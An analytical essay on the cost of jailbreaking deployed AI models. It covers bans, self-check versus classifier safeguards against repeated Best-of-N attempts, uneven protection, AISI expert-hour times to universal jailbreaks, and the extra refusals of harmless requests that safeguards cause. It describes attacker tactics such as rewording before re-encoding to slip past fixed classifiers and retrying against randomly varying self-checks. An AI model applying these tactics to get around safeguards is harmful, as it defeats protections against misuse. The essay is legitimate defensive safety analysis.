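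Bans matter more when attacks differ in how much preparation they need. In the earlier example, bans raise the cost per success from 12.5 to 70 units for the template and from 33 to 45 for the search. The template becomes the more expensive attack because its many failures use up accounts.

Bans also favour switching sooner. In the earlier example, with a Beta(0.2, 1.8) belief and preparation that uses as much budget as four attempts, the best policy was to try each attack up to five times. If every failure also carries a 5% risk of losing an account worth 100 attempts, the best policy is to switch after two failures. Preparation then accounts for a smaller share of the budget used, so there is less reason to keep retrying an attack once it is prepared.

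According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans to create meaningful friction" to prevent biological and chemical misuse of its generally available products. It is less concerned about a single harmful response because it expects that someone planning serious harm would need repeated help with problems. The ban formula supports this reasoning. With b = 5%, an attacker whose attack works 10% of the time has a 69% chance of one success before a ban, but only a 2.4% chance of ten. An attacker whose attack works half the time still has a 61% chance of ten successes, so bans work best when other safeguards have already made attacks unreliable.

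OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that it considers high-risk, so an early failure can make every later attempt less likely to succeed. If an attack works 10% of the time on a fresh account but 2% of the time after the first refusal, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 39%, compared with 88% if the rate stayed at 10%. Against such a system, an attacker should use the most promising attack first and has less to gain from retrying, even when the attack's original success rate is well known.

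### Safety checks that change their verdict

Other defences check each request for harm. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of attempts a check stops can be a poor guide to how well it resists repeated attempts. They tested two checks on Gemma 2 9B by sending re-encoded versions of 100 requests, with 100 attempts at each. A self-check, in which the model assesses the request before answering, stopped 99.8% of attempts, and a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. Yet the attack succeeded at least once on 12 requests with the self-check and 10 with the classifier.

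The self-check let through attempts on 12 requests and the classifier on 10, a difference that could easily be chance. But the classifier let through about 20 times as many attempts. At those rates, it allowed about 440 successes, compared with roughly 20 for the self-check.

In the self-check, the model writes its verdict and its answer in the same response, so the verdict is as random as the rest of the text. Sending the same input again can therefore produce a different verdict. A deterministic classifier gives the same verdict every time, so resending the input doesn't help an attacker get past it.

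Suppose a check lets 2% of harmful requests through, and the target then complies half the time, so a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time. If the check's verdict is drawn independently on each attempt, 100 repeats of one request have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the check always gives the same verdict for the same request, 98% of requests fail every time, and 100 repeats succeed for only 2% of requests.

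Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by lowering the target's temperature from 1 to 0. They compared the self-check with a separate model that always runs at temperature 0 and answers much the same question, whether a request is harmful. The table shows how many of 100 requests the attack succeeded on within 100 attempts.

| Target | No defence, temperature 1 → 0 | Self-check, 1 → 0 | Separate check, 1 → 0 |
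|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

On the three smaller models, removing randomness helped the self-check far more than the separate check. On the largest, the difference was too small to be sure of. Lowering the temperature also changes how readily a target complies, and comparing the results with the undefended target corrects for only part of that effect.

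If a defence always gives the same verdict on the same input, repeating a blocked input doesn't help, but the attacker can still change the input and get a new verdict. On Llama 3.1 8B with the classifier, repeating one re-encoded input succeeded on 13 requests. Rewording the request before each re-encoding, which is the "breadth" in the paper's title, raised this to 57. With the self-check, rewording raised the number only from 67 to 74, which could be due to chance. A fixed check therefore gives attackers a reason to switch from exact repeats to new variants and new attacks.

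A defender might try to remove that option by reducing all variants of a request to one standard form. Zhang and colleagues tried this by standardising characters, capital letters and spaces, but all 100 Best-of-N variants of each request remained distinct.

Some defences make each attempt less likely to work but protect few requests from repeated attempts. One that paraphrases the input five times and takes a vote cut success per attempt from about 50% to 33% on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, so an attacker needed about 1.5 times as many attempts per success. That increase matters little to an attacker who can make 100 attempts, because the number of requests on which the attack succeeded within that limit fell by only two on Llama and four on Qwen.

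The success counts overstate the harm. In the main round of tests, the re-encoding attack got past the self-check on 67 requests with Llama, 22 with Qwen and 15 with Gemma. Only 24, 8 and 1 of these, respectively, produced answers with usable detail. The result for Gemma is consistent with zero.

Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), Anthropic's new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to exploit it. Repeating a blocked input can still work if every attempt has a small independent chance of passing, but if the remaining 1% consists of a few inputs that always pass, the attacker has to find one of them.

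OpenAI avoids this ambiguity in one of its tests of Astra by reporting results for each attacker budget. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if none of them gets unsafe help. For prompt injections, the company instead reports an average per query, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, this rise would increase the average number of attempts per success from 27 to about 476. An attacker would still have a 19% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts.

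### Even or uneven protection

A developer also has to decide how to spread protection across requests. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli argues that uneven protection makes a model safer against large budgets and weaker against small ones. He compares models with the same average barrier, which is −ln p, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. For example, attempts on model A might succeed 1% of the time for every request, while attempts on model B succeed 10% of the time for half of the requests and 0.1% for the other half. Both models have an average barrier of 4.6.

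| Attempts per request | Success on A (even) | Success on B (uneven) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 33% |
| 100 | 63% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 82% |

An attacker who makes only a few attempts succeeds more often against B, because some of its requests are easy. After many attempts, the attacker has succeeded on practically every request in A but still fails on B's hard ones. Biroli therefore advises defenders to accept some weak spots in exchange for a few very high barriers.

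The advice makes most sense for a developer who can't limit attempts, as with a model that anyone can download. A provider that bans accounts after a few failures keeps most attackers in the top rows of the table, where spreading protection evenly works better. Success rates also count all requests equally, but a developer would want the highest barriers around the most dangerous ones. A developer may be able to raise some barriers without lowering others, so the choice between A and B arises only when protection is limited. Biroli tested open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that a developer can deliberately set the spread of barriers.

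### Expert hours

The most direct measure of the effort needed to attack a deployed system is how long a skilled person takes to break it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published such times in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of tests, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many different harmful requests to the same system, and found one in every system it tested.

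Getting one leading system to answer requests about biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time, while another released six months later took over seven hours. The experts broke the earlier system with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new attack for the later one. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

Protection was also uneven within and between systems. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives attack times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The easiest switch may therefore be to a less protected model, if it can give an equally useful answer. AISI found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097), so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to break.

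The time needed to find a universal jailbreak has not risen steadily in later systems. The Decoder reported in 2026 that AISI took six hours to develop one for malicious cyber requests to GPT-5.5. According to the security site Penligent, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU-hours.

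Automation can also reduce the expert hours an attack requires. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool mostly needs computation and calls to the target, so a figure of seven human hours no longer describes the resources required.

Someone who reads about an attack needs much less effort to use it than the person who found it, as AISI's 10-minute result shows. Anthropic accounts for this in its draft scale for jailbreak severity, which scores discoverability, or how easily a malicious person can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the highest score, and one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

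Jailbreak reporting programmes try to keep attacks expensive by getting finders to tell the developer first. If the developer fixes the flaw quickly, the next attacker has to search for another. Anthropic runs a programme for Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws, and AISI lists bounties for bypassing safeguards among the defences companies use.

### What a time-limited test can show

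Finding a jailbreak in a test proves that one exists and that a particular team could find it in a particular time, but it is much weaker evidence of the average time. If search times follow an exponential distribution, which assumes a constant chance of success per hour, a single result of seven hours gives a 95% interval for the average of about 2 to 280 hours.

The 40-fold gap between AISI's two systems is better evidence. If both took the same time to break on average, the later one would take at least 40 times as long in only 1 of 41 pairs of tests. The true ratio could still be far from 40. Part of the gap also comes from other people's published work, since an already public attack broke the earlier system.

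Like a run of failed attempts, a test that finds nothing sets only a limit, in this case a lower limit on the average search time. Under the same assumption, 40 hours without a success rules out an average below about 13 hours at 95% confidence. Ruling out an average below 100 hours takes 300 hours without a success. These limits apply only to testers who use similar methods.

The system may also change after the test. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times in response to AISI's jailbreak, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduced and fixed the jailbreaks that testers reported, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones. Fixing known attacks makes the system harder to attack for people who would have copied them, but it's unclear how much harder it becomes for people prepared to search for new ones.

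Developers' own tests have the opposite bias in one respect. Much of OpenAI's red teaming of Astra used the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't see. An outsider with the same skill and computing power would probably need longer to find the same attacks.

### The burden on legitimate users

Every safeguard that stops attackers also stops some legitimate users. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around harmful cybersecurity requests, where its classifiers block some harmless requests to miss fewer harmful ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned before the launch that the safeguards would create more friction than the company ultimately wants, and could slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

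In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra gave unsafe responses to 0.2% of the most severe requests, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 2.2% of harmless requests, compared with Sol's 1.1%. If independent attempts succeeded at those unsafe-response rates, an attacker would need an average of 500 attempts for one success against Astra, instead of 18 against Sol. Doubling a small rate of needless refusals seems a reasonable trade for that, at least in a field where the worst outcomes are very severe and few people have a legitimate need for the riskiest answers.

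If a provider only blocks individual messages, a blocked attacker loses one attempt and can try again, while a legitimate user may give up on the task. Counting suspicious messages per account distinguishes attackers from legitimate users better. Suppose a provider bans any account with five flagged messages out of 100, and its classifier flags 1% of an ordinary user's messages at random. About 0.3% of ordinary users would lose their accounts per 100 messages. An attacker whose messages are flagged half the time would be banned after about ten messages on average.

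But the same rule would ban more security researchers than other users by mistake, because finding and fixing weaknesses can look like an attack and cause more false alarms. If the classifier flags 10% of a researcher's harmless messages, the rule would ban 98% of such researchers.

Vetted access can reduce that burden. Under OpenAI's standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of defensive tasks that require a working demonstration of a software flaw. With Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved organisations, it completed 92%. Approved accounts are also harder to replace than ordinary ones, so the threat of a ban is more effective. However, they are more valuable to thieves, and OpenAI includes compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for.
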